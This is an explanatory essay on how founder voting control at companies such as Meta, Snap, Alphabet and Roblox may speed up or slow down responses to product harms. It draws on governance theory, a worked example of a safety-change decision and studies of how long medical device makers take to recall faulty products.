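# What founder-controlled tech firms show about responding to emerging product harms

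## Sorting companies by who can overrule the founder, and dating their responses

At some of the largest technology companies, founders hold most of the votes even though outside investors supply most of the money. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta this way, as Evan Spiegel and Bobby Murphy do Snap. At Apple and Microsoft, each share carries one vote and no single holder has a majority, so shareholders who lose confidence in management can replace the directors.

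When a product turns out to hurt people, staff have to notice the problem, and someone with authority has to accept a fix that may reduce the product's use and revenue. Investors, lawyers and regulators disagree about whether a founder whom nobody can outvote speeds up or delays that response. Settling the question requires a way to distinguish founder-controlled companies from others and to measure how long each took to act.

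### Shares, votes and the wedge

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's profits and, usually, one vote at shareholder meetings. Shareholders use their votes mainly to elect the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. The charter, the company's founding legal document, sets how many votes each share carries.

Dual-class stock gives one class of shares more votes per share than another. The classes have identical economic rights (Fisch and Solomon, *Dual Class Stock*, 2023), so a founder's ten-vote share and a pension fund's one-vote share earn the same dividend. Ten to one is a common ratio, but companies have issued shares with as many as 100 votes, and a few have sold shares with no votes to the public. Google's founders brought the structure into the technology industry when they listed their company in 2004, and many others have since copied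 them.

The wedge is the controller's share of a company's votes minus their share of its equity, or economic value. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document sent to shareholders before the annual meeting, lists about 2,196 million Class A shares, with one vote each, and 342 million Class B shares, with ten votes each, as of 1 April 2026. Zuckerberg controlled 341.8 million of the Class B shares, which gave him 60.8% of the votes (3,418 million of 5,620 million) but only 13.5% of the equity (341.8 million of 2,538 million shares). Meta's wedge was therefore about 47 points. The rounded figures in *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes* (Gioino, 2026) give 48 points.

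The voting ratio also determines how small a stake can keep control. If the founder's shares carry *k* votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder has a majority with any stake above 1/(*k* + 1) of the equity. That threshold is one-eleventh, or 9.1%, with ten-vote shares and 4.8% with twenty-vote shares. Zuckerberg's Class B shares turn into one-vote shares when he sells them, but he holds 13.5% of the equity, so he could sell nearly a third of his holding and still win an ordinary vote on his own. Meta's October 2026 plan for a class of non-voting shares would let him sell even more and keep control.

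### Who can overrule the founder

A founder can have a wide wedge between their share of votes and their share of equity and still be open to challenge. *The Social Costs (and Benefits) of Dual-Class Stock* (Shill, 2023) reports that the Ford family has about 2% of the carmaker's equity and 40% of its votes, a wedge of 38 points that still leaves the family short of a majority. A founder can also have control without a wedge. Someone who owns 60% of a company with one vote per share controls the company with a wedge of zero. Sorting companies therefore requires asking who can remove the chief executive, who can block a decision, and who can change the charter.

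Zuckerberg casts most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so the other shareholders cannot, even together, defeat a measure he supports or pass one he opposes. A charter amendment to abolish the ten-vote shares would need his votes too. The directors could in theory dismiss him, but they all stand for election each year, and his votes decide those elections. Meta is thus a founder-controlled firm, meaning that one or more founders hold enough votes to decide every shareholder vote. A conventionally governed firm has one vote per share and no shareholder who can decide votes alone.

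Snap gives public shareholders even less power than Meta does. Their shares have no votes, and they cannot nominate directors or file shareholder proposals, according to Snap's *2025 Annual Report*. Spiegel and Murphy together control over 99% of the votes, and Spiegel alone may exercise control. Shill put the two founders' equity at about 9% in 2023, so their share of the votes exceeds their share of the equity by roughly 90 points.

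Larry Page and Sergey Brin have majority control of Alphabet, Google's parent company, only when they vote together. Alphabet (2026) reported that Page held 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3% on 6 April 2026, for a combined 52.7%. If they disagreed, the other shareholders' votes would decide the outcome. *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a 2026 shareholder proposal for equal voting listed by the investor network PRI, puts the pair's combined equity at under 11%.

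Roblox, an online game platform popular with children, had 47.1 million Class B shares and 661.6 million Class A shares on 30 January 2026, according to Roblox (2026). Class B makes up less than 7% of the shares but has about 59% of the votes, because Roblox gave each Class B share twenty votes when it listed in 2021. The founder and chief executive, David Baszucki, has held nearly all of Class B since the listing. Roblox directors serve staggered three-year terms, and Baszucki stood for a term ending in 2029, according to Boardroom Alpha (2026), a governance data service. Staggered terms usually slow down an outsider who wants to take over a board, but they add little for a founder with a majority of the votes, because no outsider could win the seats anyway.

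Reddit fits neither group neatly. It has two classes of voting stock, and its co-founder Steve Huffman is chief executive. But Advance, the magazine group that once owned Reddit, can designate two directors, and certain major corporate actions need its approval, according to Quartr's *Reddit (RDDT) Proxy filing summary* (2026). Huffman therefore needs the consent of a non-founder shareholder for those actions, however many votes he holds.

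The table applies the test to eleven companies. The date belongs to the entry, because control can change within a single transaction.

| Company and date | Votes | Who can remove the chief executive | Who can block a decision | Who can change the charter | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, April 2026 | Zuckerberg 60.8% | Only a board that Zuckerberg elects | Zuckerberg | Nobody without Zuckerberg | Founder-controlled |
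| Alphabet, April 2026 | Page 27.4%, Brin 25.3% | A board that Page and Brin elect together | Page and Brin together | Nobody without at least one of them, in practice | Founder-controlled, jointly |
| Snap, December 2025 | Spiegel and Murphy over 99% | Only a board that Spiegel can replace | Spiegel | Nobody without Spiegel | Founder-controlled |
| Pinterest's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), March 2026 | Ben Silbermann 35.3%, Paul Sciarra 31.2% | The board, which the two can elect together | The two together | Nobody without at least one of them | Founder votes, hired chief executive |
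| Reddit, April 2026 | Two voting classes | The board, with two seats for Advance to fill | Advance, on certain major actions | Board and shareholders, subject to Advance's rights | Mixed |
| Roblox, January 2026 | Class B about 59% | Only a board that Baszucki elects | Baszucki | Nobody without Baszucki | Founder-controlled |
| ByteDance, 2023 | Private; founder has about 20% of equity and reportedly most votes | Probably the founder | Probably the founder | Probably the founder | Probably founder-controlled |
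| Apple, 2026 | One per share | The board | A majority of shareholders | Board and shareholders | Conventionally governed |
| Microsoft, 2026 | One per share | The board | A majority of shareholders | Board and shareholders | Conventionally governed |
| Amazon, 2026 | One per share; founder has roughly a tenth at most | The board | A majority of shareholders | Board and shareholders | Conventionally governed |
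| Twitter, early 2022 | One per share | The board | A majority of shareholders | Board and shareholders | Conventionally governed |

Shareholders do not vote on most business decisions at any of these companies, such as the default settings of an app. The column on blocking covers matters that reach a shareholder meeting. Outside shareholders can influence other decisions only indirectly, through the possibility that they will replace directors who ignore them. That possibility exists at Apple but not at Snap.

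### Companies that fit the test badly

Amazon had one class of shares throughout the 27 years its founder, Jeff Bezos, ran it, and the board could have dismissed him at any time. But directors seldom dismiss a founder whose company is thriving, so Amazon under Bezos may have behaved much like a company he controlled. The formal power to dismiss a founder can still matter, as it did at Twitter. Its co-founder Jack Dorsey was chief executive with only a few percent of the stock when Elliott, a hedge fund known for pressing companies to change their management, bought in and sought his removal in 2020. Dorsey kept the job then, but Elliott won a board seat, and Dorsey left the post in November 2021. A founder in his position had to consider the risk of dismissal in a way that Zuckerberg has not.

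Private companies don't publish ownership tables. TikTok's chief executive told the US Congress in March 2023 that Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's Chinese parent ByteDance, held about 20% of the company. Press reports have credited Zhang with most of the votes. In 2021, a Chinese state-backed investor took 1% of an important ByteDance subsidiary and gained a seat on its board. This arrangement resembles the "golden shares" that Fisch and Solomon describe, which let a state veto certain decisions. Who can overrule ByteDance's founder therefore depends partly on arrangements outside its shareholder register, as is also the case at the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI.

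Pinterest is hard to classify among listed companies because its founders have kept voting control but given up management. Silbermann and Sciarra together own about 12% of the shares but cast two-thirds of the votes, because their Class B shares carry twenty votes each. Bill Ready, who runs the company, has under 1%. He took over in 2022, when Pinterest was losing users and facing pressure from activist investors, and has reversed some of Silbermann's initiatives, according to The Information's *Pinterest*. A partner at Elliott sits on the board under an agreement by which Elliott bought $1 billion of Pinterest's debt in March 2026. Outsiders have therefore had real influence, at least while the two founders chose not to outvote them. Alphabet's founders, Page and Brin, also still have a voting majority, though they gave up their executive posts in December 2019 and a hired chief executive,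 Sundar Pichai, has run the company since.

In cases like these, the person who learns of a harm is not the person who could overrule the response. It seems best to sort such companies by who holds voting control and to record separately who was running them. The sorting should also reflect the company's structure when it made the decision. For example, a change Twitter shipped in 2021 belongs with the conventionally governed firms, but one it shipped in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company, does not.

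### What counts as a product harm

A product harm is an injury to users or other people, excluding losses to investors, that the company could reduce by changing the product, its default settings or its rules. Shill likewise separates the harm founder control does to shareholders, which has occupied corporate lawyers for decades, from the harm it does to society. The two call for different evidence, since a founder who keeps a profitable but dangerous feature may enrich the other owners.

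The lawsuits that Snap describes to its investors give an idea of the range of alleged harms. Some plaintiffs allege that the app's design is addictive and damages minors' mental health. Others hold the company responsible for fentanyl poisonings after drug deals that users arranged on the platform, or for sexual exploitation that began there. A company can more plausibly argue that it had little to change in the drug and exploitation cases, which concern what some users did to others using the app, than in the addiction cases, which concern what the company built. Snap says that it has strong defences to all of these claims. Courts take many years to rule on causes, so a comparison of response times has to begin from the point at which the company had reason to act on what it knew. An *emerging* harm is therefore one on which the evidence was still incomplete at that point.

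### From the first warning to the finished change

A response passes through four stages. In detection, someone finds signs of the harm, perhaps in user complaints, a researcher's survey or a call from a journalist. In escalation, the finding reaches people with the authority to change the product. In the decision stage, they choose what to do, which may mean commissioning more research or picking a weaker fix that costs less. In rollout, the company builds the change and delivers it to users, often country by country.

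Each stage can stall for its own reasons. Alphabet's board, for example, oversees risk through reports from management, including an annual company-wide risk assessment. A warning raised only in that assessment could take months to reach a director, even if nobody decided to hold it back. Voting control most directly affects the decision stage and has little effect on whether a support team keeps good records, so a slow overall response may have nothing to do with the founder.

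The knowledge date is the earliest date on which records show that the company knew of a harm. The action date is when a change addressing the harm reached users. The response time is the interval between the two dates.

The choice of starting date can change how two companies compare. Suppose researchers at company A write up a harm in January 2020. Their report reaches the chief executive a year later, she approves a fix in July 2021, and users get it in January 2022. Company B has the same problem but no research team. It learns of the harm in July 2021 from a newspaper story about both companies, and also delivers a fix in January 2022. Company A took two years and company B six months if the count starts when each company first learned of the harm, but both took six months if it starts with the newspaper story.

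| Clock starts with | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest internal record | 24 months | 6 months |
| Chief executive's first briefing | 12 months | 6 months |
| Newspaper story | 6 months | 6 months |

Users of both companies waited equally long, but company A looks four times slower by the internal record because it looked for the harm. Ranking companies by knowledge date alone would therefore favor companies that didn't investigate. Lawsuits and leaks add a second bias in the same direction, since internal documents mostly become public through them. A heavily sued company will tend to have an early, well-documented knowledge date, while a rival with the same history and fewer lawsuits will appear to have found out later.

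A company's response can be timed from when it first knew of a harm internally or from a public event, such as a published study or a regulator's warning. The internal date is the better measure of willingness to act because it shows how long the company knew before responding. A public event that reached every company at once gives them all the same starting date but leaves out the years before it. A careful comparison reports both dates where both exist. It also has to define what counts as knowledge. A written finding by staff whose job was to look for such problems is much stronger evidence that a company knew than one angry message to a help desk.

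The end of the interval needs similar care, because companies often announce a safety feature long before most users have it, or apply it only to new accounts. An optional setting that few people switch on may barely reduce the harm. Some companies never act, so an average over completed responses leaves out the slowest cases and makes whichever group has more of them look faster. The remedy is to keep these cases in the data as unfinished, with the time elapsed so far, as is standard in medical studies that end before every patient has recovered.

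### Too few comparable companies

The main weakness of the comparison, which better dates cannot fix, is the shortage of comparable companies without founder control. Nearly all the large platforms with young users are founder-controlled: Instagram through Meta, Snapchat through Snap, YouTube through Alphabet, Roblox, and very probably TikTok through ByteDance. The conventionally governed companies in the group are Apple, which mainly sells devices, Microsoft, which mainly sells software to businesses, Amazon, which runs shops and data centres, and Twitter before its sale. Twitter was the only social network of any size among them, but it was smaller than Instagram or YouTube, had an older audience, and its record under that structure ends in October 2022.

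If the founder-controlled platforms turn out to be slower to respond to harms to teenagers, the cause might be the founders, or it might be that a company that depends on teenagers' attention has more to lose by acting. Founders also don't gain control at random. Shill, drawing on earlier research, reports that whether founders get extra votes seems to depend mainly on their bargaining power when the company goes public. Investors accept weak votes in companies they badly want to own, which are often the fastest-growing ones. Fast growth can itself strain a safety team, so founder control could be linked to slow responses even if it didn't cause them.

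Matching companies on single product features solves part of the problem. Microsoft owns Minecraft, where children build and play with strangers much as they do on Roblox. Amazon owns Twitch, whose live broadcasts resemble those on YouTube. Comparing how the companies in each pair handled the same danger, such as adults contacting children, holds the type of product roughly constant, but the financial stakes still differ. Minecraft brings in a small part of Microsoft's revenue, while Roblox is the whole of Baszucki's company, so a chat restriction that barely affects Microsoft's financial results could noticeably hurt Roblox's.

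## Why founder control might speed up or slow down a response

Scholars developed most theories of founder control to explain how it affects outside shareholders. Their arguments also apply to dangerous products, but some are weaker there because they concern business projects whose gains go to the company, while the gains from a safety change often go to others.

### Why a founder might act sooner

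Removing a harmful feature usually reduces revenue immediately, while the benefits come later and are harder to measure. Managers may put off that loss if shareholders can dismiss them for it, but a founder who controls the company can accept it without anyone's agreement. The founder may also care more about the company's future because it is their life's work.

The idea that control lets a founder absorb losses owes much to *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), by the law professors Goshen and Hamdani. The paper explains why founders insist on control even when they do not intend to enrich themselves at other shareholders' expense. In its account, an entrepreneur has an "idiosyncratic vision", a strategy that she believes will beat the market return but whose value she cannot prove to outsiders. Carrying it out takes years, and investors who backed her at the start may lose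 faith after a setback because they cannot tell whether incompetence, a passing obstacle or bad luck caused it. Control protects her if they change their minds, and if she turns out to be right, all shareholders gain in proportion to their shares.

Investors controlled Henry Ford's first two car companies and pressed him to start selling while he wanted to go on perfecting the design. They shut down the first company and replaced him at the second. He insisted on control of the third, the Ford Motor Company. In a dispute over product safety, a founder may likewise want to hold a product back while investors want to sell it.

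*Dual Class IPOs, Share Recapitalizations, and Unifications* (Chemmanur and Jiao, 2006) models a similar worry mathematically. A manager taking a company public chooses between a long-term project and a short-term one. The long-term project is worth more if a talented manager runs it, but it shows fewer early signs of success. Investors can see which project he has chosen but not whether he is talented. With one vote per share, a rival may appear before the long-term project has succeeded, and shareholders who think it is going badly may vote for the rival, even a less able one. The manager may choose the short-term project because he foresees this. Giving him extra votes removes the danger, but also lets an untalented manager stop making an effort without losing his job.

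Investors allow for both possibilities in the price they pay for the shares. In the model, managers choose extra votes and the long-term project when their reputation is high and the long-term project is much better. They choose one vote per share and the short-term project when their reputation is low and the two projects are worth about the same. In the model, therefore, protection from shareholders makes founders more patient under particular conditions, but not in every case.

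A safety change can be a long-term project in this sense. Limiting strangers' messages to children cuts activity this quarter but may spare the company lawsuits and bans years later. The argument assumes that investors would punish the company in the meantime, and Goshen and Hamdani acknowledge that economists disagree about whether stock markets are that short-sighted. If investors valued the avoided lawsuits correctly, a hired chief executive could make the change without fearing their reaction. But the argument can still hold if investors merely know less than management. They see the fall in use immediately but cannot easily tell whether the safety change caused it, because an executive whose product was failing would also have reason to blame the change.

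A founder's ability to act without a coalition is a smaller advantage than it may seem. The chief executive of a conventionally governed firm could order the same change without a shareholder vote, but would need the board to stay patient for several quarters afterwards. A founder also has unusual authority to settle disputes between growth and safety teams, but can reject a change as quickly as approve it. This authority makes decisions faster, but not more likely to favor users.

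The response then depends on what the founder wants. Pacces (2023), in *Controlling Shareholders and Sustainable Corporate Governance*, lists reasons for a controller to care more than a hired manager about succeeding: pride, reputation, the prospect of selling control at a premium, and a fortune tied up in one company. But a founder attached to a product may defend it. Goshen and Hamdani's definition requires the entrepreneur to believe in her vision, though they accept that she may be wrong. A founder who has been right for years while outsiders doubted him could easily see a report of harm as more of the same doubt.

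Pacces argues that a controller with most of his wealth in the company will not persist with his vision once the stock market strongly signals that it is failing, because persisting would ruin him. But share prices follow profits, and a product can keep making money while it hurts the people who use it. His argument therefore applies mainly to harms that reduce revenue by driving away users or advertisers.

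### Why a founder might act later

*The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2019) is the best-known statement of the opposing case. When shareholders are dispersed, a manager owns little stock but can lose his job. A majority shareholder can't be removed, but he bears most of the losses from his own mistakes. Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that a controller with a small equity stake and a majority of the votes faces neither restraint.

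The smaller a controller's equity stake, the less reason he has to avoid decisions that benefit him but harm the company. Suppose a decision gives the controller a private benefit worth *B*, which other shareholders do not share, and lowers the company's value by *L*. A controller who owns a fraction *a* of the equity bears *aL* of the loss, so he refrains only if *aL* is greater than *B*, which means *L* must be greater than *B*/*a*. With a private benefit of $100 million, a controller with 25% of the equity refrains once the company's loss passes $400 million, while a controller with 5% refrains only once it passes $2 billion. At 13%, roughly Mark Zuckerberg's stake in Meta, the threshold is about $769 million.

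This argument has a gap when applied to product harms. The small stake also shrinks the founder's share of whatever the company earns by leaving the harm alone, so a founder who cares only about money would weigh a safety change as any other shareholder does. Delay follows only if the founder gets something private from the existing product, such as pride in its design, the influence that comes with a larger audience, or not having to admit a mistake. Many founders probably do. But by the same formula, a private wish to be known for protecting children would speed up a response, because a founder with 13% pays only 13 cents of each dollar the safety change costs the company.

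The controller's stake can also shrink over time. Bebchuk and Kastiel collected the charter terms of dual-class companies and found that, in a substantial majority, the controller could keep control with less than 10% of the equity. But Pacces cites evidence from Dharmapala and Khanna that controllers mostly do not sell down their stakes to diversify their wealth.

Critics also say that nobody can force a founder to correct an error, but Aran and Pollman (2023) argue in *Ousted* that founders with voting control resign under pressure fairly regularly. Money troubles, legal threats, angry employees and bad publicity can all make staying on worse than leaving. Adam Neumann, for example, had arranged to keep voting control of WeWork, an office-rental company, when it tried to list its shares, but he had to step down after investors balked at the valuation and the listing collapsed. Aran and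 Pollman concede that such pressure has limits and that some founders withstand it. The pressure also tends to come once a problem has become a crisis, which is late for acting on early evidence.

A conventional board may respond no faster than a founder-controlled one, as the case of Jeff Bezos at Amazon suggested. In *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law*, Hamdani and Kastiel (2023) argue that celebrated chief executives have great power over directors even without extra voting rights, because investors and directors think them uniquely valuable. That power fades when investors lose faith in the chief executive, so companies with and without founder control may differ mainly after things have gone wrong.

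Founder control may also delay a response by discouraging executives from reporting problems. An executive at a conventionally governed firm who disagrees with the chief executive can go to directors with the power to overrule him. At a founder-controlled firm, the directors owe their seats to the founder, so the executive takes the same career risk for a smaller chance of success. The directors may also stop asking about problems. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware's Dual Class Dilemma* gives the example of Uber, whose directors did not look into the pre-purchase checks on a deal that involved technology stolen from Google. Uber later fired the key hire and gave Google stock valued at $245 million to settle the claims.

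Hired chief executives also punish employees who bring bad news, though, and a founder who still works on the product every day may hear of trouble before a hired executive who reads summaries. Theory offers little help in choosing between these possibilities. Chemmanur and Jiao's model, for instance, includes a manager, investors and rivals but no employees, and only internal records can show where a warning stopped.

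### When other shareholders would not want the fix either

The argument that founder control speeds up a response assumes that shareholders would resist a safety change that serves the company's interests, while the argument that it causes delay assumes that they would demand one. But if users bear most of the harm, even patient and well-informed shareholders may prefer to leave the product as it is, and giving them more votes would not help anyone the product injures.

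Shill makes this point about dual-class stock in general. A social cost, or externality, is a harm that a business imposes on others and does not pay for. For example, a firm deciding whether to open a factory may weigh only its own costs and benefits and ignore the smoke that settles on its neighbors. Shill identifies two kinds that he thinks are distinctive of founder control.

A "frolic" is something a founder does with the company that has little to do with the vision investors paid for. Shill's examples include large gifts to the founder's old school and a refusal, on personal grounds, to give employees legally required insurance. An "exploit" follows the vision too closely. The founder uses the extra votes to build an enormous company, then uses its size in ways that hurt others, for example by spending heavily on politics to keep regulators away. Outside shareholders might object to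 a frolic, but they have much less reason to object to an exploit because it makes them money. Shill therefore does not think investors are the right people to police exploits.

Most product harms do not fit neatly into either category. A recommendation system that keeps teenagers awake is part of the ordinary business, and a conventionally governed company could build one too. Shill deliberately leaves aside social costs that might merely be more common under founder control, though he thinks it plausible that such firms are more intent on profit at any social cost. The nearest fit is an exploit in which the founder's control helped the company grow so large that a single bad default now reaches billions of people. Even then, the founder's votes are a better explanation for the scale of the harm than for a slow response to it.

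He also describes the benefits, but does not claim to know whether they outweigh the drawbacks. Founders who can keep control may be more willing to list their companies, which would give the public more technology firms to invest in. Firms that grow quickly under a protected founder can also benefit others through cheap or free products, new knowledge and tax revenue. A regulator who slowed such a firm to prevent harm would need to account for the loss of these benefits.

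Some investors have a financial reason to care about harm to others. A pension fund that owns a slice of every large company loses money on its other holdings when one company damages the wider economy. Battocletti, Enriques and Romano (2023) argue that such investors would take part of the damage into account, while a controlling founder, whose wealth is mostly in one company, would not. They would limit dual-class stock at firms large enough to do systemic harm, but would not ban it generally. Dharmapala and Khanna (2021) argue in *Controlling Externalities* that dual-class stock could in principle give a founder the same interest as these investors, because he can keep control with a smaller stake and spread the rest of his wealth across other companies. This reasoning applies better to carbon emissions than to harms to users such as teenage depression, which barely affects the value of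 a pension fund's other holdings.

Pacces argues that a controlling shareholder can hold to a costly social goal even when abandoning it would be more profitable. Writing about climate change, he says diversified investors can push managers to cut emissions but cannot commit to unproven technology. When the old technology becomes more profitable, they will drop their promises and replace managers who keep theirs. Family-owned newspapers are an older example. According to Fisch and Solomon, media companies saw unequal voting rights as a way to protect their journalism from investors, and the Sulzberger family kept the high-vote shares when it listed the New York Times in 1967.

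His argument shows only that controllers can pursue such goals, and he proposes that investors write conditions into the share structure to make sure they do. He also concedes that companies under short-term pressure adapt faster to technology that others have already proved. Many remedies for product harms are already familiar, such as private accounts by default, age checks and limits on messages from strangers. By his reasoning, founders should have an advantage in inventing new protections, but conventionally governed firms may be quicker to copy existing ones.

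### One safety change, decided by a founder, a board and a regulator

To compare these arguments, suppose a company could spare its users $300 million of harm by changing a feature, but would lose $100 million in profit. The founder owns 13% of the equity and controls the votes. Without founder control, a board answering to dispersed shareholders would try to maximize the company's value. A regulator would count everyone's gains and losses.

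If the company has no prospect of paying for the harm, the board refuses the change because it sees a loss of 100, and the founder refuses because of a loss of 13. The regulator requires the change because it would save 300 at a cost of 100.

Suppose that courts might make the company pay the full $300 million if it does nothing. At a 20% chance, the expected liability is $60 million, which is still less than the $100 million cost of acting. At a 50% chance, it is $150 million, so acting brings a net gain of $50 million to the company and $6.5 million to the founder, and both go ahead. Both favor acting once the chance exceeds one in three, since the founder's 13% share applies equally to the costs and the savings. Damages don't change the regulator's answer, because they only transfer money from the company to its users.

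Founders with private motives behave differently. Suppose one founder values the existing design at $10 million for personal reasons, and another values being known for safety at $10 million. The table gives each decision-maker's net gain from making the change, in millions of dollars.

| Who decides | No liability | Expected liability of 60 | Expected liability of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder who cares only about money | −13: refuses | −5.2: refuses | +6.5: acts |
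| Founder attached to the old design | −23: refuses | −15.2: refuses | −3.5: refuses |
| Founder who values safety | −3: refuses | +4.8: acts | +16.5: acts |
| Board for dispersed shareholders | −100: refuses | −40: refuses | +50: acts |
| Regulator | +200: requires it | +200: requires it | +200: requires it |

A board makes the change once the chance of paying reaches 33%. The founder attached to the old design waits until it reaches 59%, and the one who values safety acts at anything above 8%. Because the founder holds only a 13% stake, a personal preference worth 10 distorts the company's decision by 77 (10 divided by 13%), in whichever direction the preference points. A founder who valued safety at more than 13 would make the change with no threat of liability.

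Because lawsuits take years, a founder may act on a harm when a hired chief executive would not. A hired executive who fears dismissal before the lawsuits end might count an expected liability of 150 at half its value. He would then refuse to act, because 75 is less than the 100 that acting costs. A founder secure in his post would count the whole 150 and act. This argument applies Chemmanur and Jiao's mechanism to safety, and its strength depends on how much hired executives actually discount the future.

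A direct shareholder vote to reduce harm could pass more easily when ownership is dispersed. Pacces reports a finding by the economists Broccardo, Hart and Zingales that when each investor owns a tiny part of a company, even mild concern for others is enough to make them vote for a costly improvement. For example, somebody with a millionth of the shares would give up $100 to help spare strangers $300 million of harm. Many people would accept that, so if the funds that hold their shares voted as they wished, shareholders could approve a change that the board had refused. At a founder-controlled firm, the same vote would fail unless the founder agreed.

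CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) explains that Delaware, where many large US companies register, allows directors to consider such wishes but does not require them to.

The regulator does best in the table because the example assumes it knows the right numbers. While a harm is still emerging, nobody knows whether the figure is 300 or 80, and if it is 80, a regulator who required the change would destroy $20 million of value.

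### What the evidence should show if each argument is right

Comparing founder-controlled firms with conventionally governed ones may not show what a ban on founder control would do. Eldar (2023), in *Dual-Class IPOs*, notes that many founders who could not keep control would stay private instead, where they would disclose less and avoid the scrutiny of a stock market listing. The comparison can still help distinguish between the explanations, because they differ on where delays should occur and for which harms.

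- If market pressure holds companies back, founder-controlled firms should act sooner on harms that are expensive to fix and slow to pay off. They should have no lead on cheap fixes.
- If the absence of anyone to correct the founder causes delay, the extra time should fall between the founder's first briefing and the decision. Changes should also bunch after lawsuits, scandals and falls in the share price.
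- If bad news does not travel upward, the extra time should come earlier, between the first written finding by staff and that briefing.
- If small stakes distort decisions, the founders who hold the least equity should stray furthest from what a board would do. Snap's founders, whose stake is smaller, should stray further than Zuckerberg, though two companies are too few to test this.
- If shareholders and founders alike disregard harm to users, both groups should be slow until a court or regulator makes the harm expensive, and both should then speed up.
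- If founders' private motives matter most, response times should vary more among founder-controlled firms than among the others. One company could be quick on a harm that troubles its founder and slow on a harm he disputes, and its policy could change abruptly when he changes his mind or sells.
- If Pacces is right, founder-controlled firms should be the first to try untested protections, and conventionally governed firms should be faster to adopt protections that have already worked elsewhere.

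## What studies of many companies have found

One company's history can fit several of these predictions at once, so testing them requires many companies and a reliable record of when each knew of a danger and when it acted. Such records exist for medical devices. A manufacturer that recalls a device in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical products, when it became aware of the defect. That date and the date of the recall correspond closely to when the company knew of the danger and when it acted.

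### How long companies take to recall a faulty device

*CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties* (Darby, Ketchen and colleagues, 2023) examined 2,144 recalls by 50 publicly traded medical device makers between 2002 and 2015. The FDA issues guidelines but relies on companies to start recalls, and the chief executive has a large say in the final decision, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *CEO stock ownership affects medical device recall timing*.

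Medical device companies recalled products later when their chief executive owned more of the stock. Becker's Hospital Review's *Device recall delays linked to CEO stock shares, study finds* reports a 26-day difference between companies whose chief executives' stakes differed by 2 percentage points. The difference was even larger for the most dangerous devices.

Darby and colleagues used time-to-event analysis, which medical researchers use to keep unfinished cases in the data. Suppose five companies learn of a defect. Three fix it, after 3, 5 and 8 months. The other two have done nothing when researchers stop watching them, at 6 and 12 months. The three finished cases alone average 5.3 months.

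The Kaplan–Meier method, a common form of time-to-event analysis, recalculates the share of companies still waiting each time one of them acts. At 3 months one of five companies acts, leaving 80% still waiting. At 5 months one of the remaining four acts, leaving three-quarters of 80%, or 60%. The company that researchers watched for only 6 months then drops out of the calculation because nobody knows what it did next. At 8 months one of the last two acts, leaving half of 60%, or 30%. The median response time is 8 months because that is when the share still waiting first drops below half.

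Darby and colleagues used a related method, the accelerated failure time model, to estimate how a company's characteristics affect the wait. The model assumes that each characteristic stretches or shrinks the waiting time *T* by a constant percentage:

log *T* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + error

If *x*₁ is the chief executive's percentage stake, each additional percentage point multiplies the wait by *e*^*b*₁. If *b*₁ were 0.1, each point would lengthen the wait by about 10.5%. *CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties* reports similar results from several other methods, including one that compared only recalls that closely resembled each other on other measures.

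The finding bears on founders only indirectly, because it concerns shares, not votes. Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument suggests that controllers with very little equity would make the worst decisions, whereas among device makers the delay grew with the stake. Both could be true, since few device makers have a controller with so little equity. Extending the estimate in a straight line to Mark Zuckerberg's 13.5% of Meta gives a delay of nearly six months, but it would be unwise to rely on an estimate applied so far outside the companies it was based on.

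An owner loses more than a salaried manager when a recall pushes down the share price, so an owner has a reason to delay the recall. But according to the University of Illinois, waiting an extra three weeks nearly doubled the average stock market penalty, mostly because of severe defects. Executives may have misjudged the penalty or hoped to avoid a recall altogether. The sample includes only defects that ended in a recall, so it cannot show how often waiting avoided one.

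### Other reasons to delay

Companies can have a reason to wait even if nobody in charge owns much stock. In *Before It's Too Late*, Mao, Dong and Lee modeled a manufacturer that cares only about profit and tested the model's implications on car industry data. The manufacturer considers delaying a recall if it notices the defect early, if publicity about the recall would badly hurt sales, or if its profit margin is high relative to the cost of the recall. A manufacturer that is willing to delay also puts less effort into investigating, especially when the defect looks likely to require a recall, so the date it learns of the defect will tend to be late as well. A fast-growing app with high margins may well face similar incentives.

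Chief executives who can lose their jobs have a further reason to hesitate. *CEO turnover after product-harm crises* reports that companies are more likely to replace the chief executive after a recall, especially a proactive one with extensive remedies for customers. Boards may be punishing the recall itself, which is the response customers would want, or they may be reacting to the defect, since the worst defects probably call for the fullest remedies. A founder with a majority of the votes has much less to fear in either case, which supports the argument that control can speed up a response.

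Mayo, Ball and Mills (2022), in *CEO Tenure and Recall Risk Management in the Consumer Products Industry*, followed 125 listed companies through 307 new chief executives and 584 voluntary recalls from 1992 to 2016. Recalls were 77% more likely in roughly the first three years of a chief executive's tenure than later. A chief executive can blame a defect on the previous management at first, but has to take responsibility for it after a decade in charge. One inference from this pattern is that founder-led companies might lack the rise in recalls that follows a change of chief executive, since founders have no predecessor to blame and tend to stay longer.

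Directors can also affect how quickly a company recalls a product. The University of Notre Dame's *Female directors are quicker to recall dangerous medical products, study shows* describes research on 4,271 recalls by 92 FDA-regulated companies from 2002 to 2013. Boards with at least one woman announced recalls of the most dangerous products 28 days sooner than all-male boards, a reduction of 35%. All-male boards therefore took about 80 days, so the 26-day difference that Darby and colleagues found is large for the industry.

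In *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions*, Wowak, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared each company with itself as the makeup of its board changed. Permanent differences between companies therefore can't explain the result, though something else that changed at the same time could. The finding suggests that a board can affect the speed of a decision in which the chief executive has the largest say. It doesn't show whether directors would have the same influence under a founder who could replace them all.

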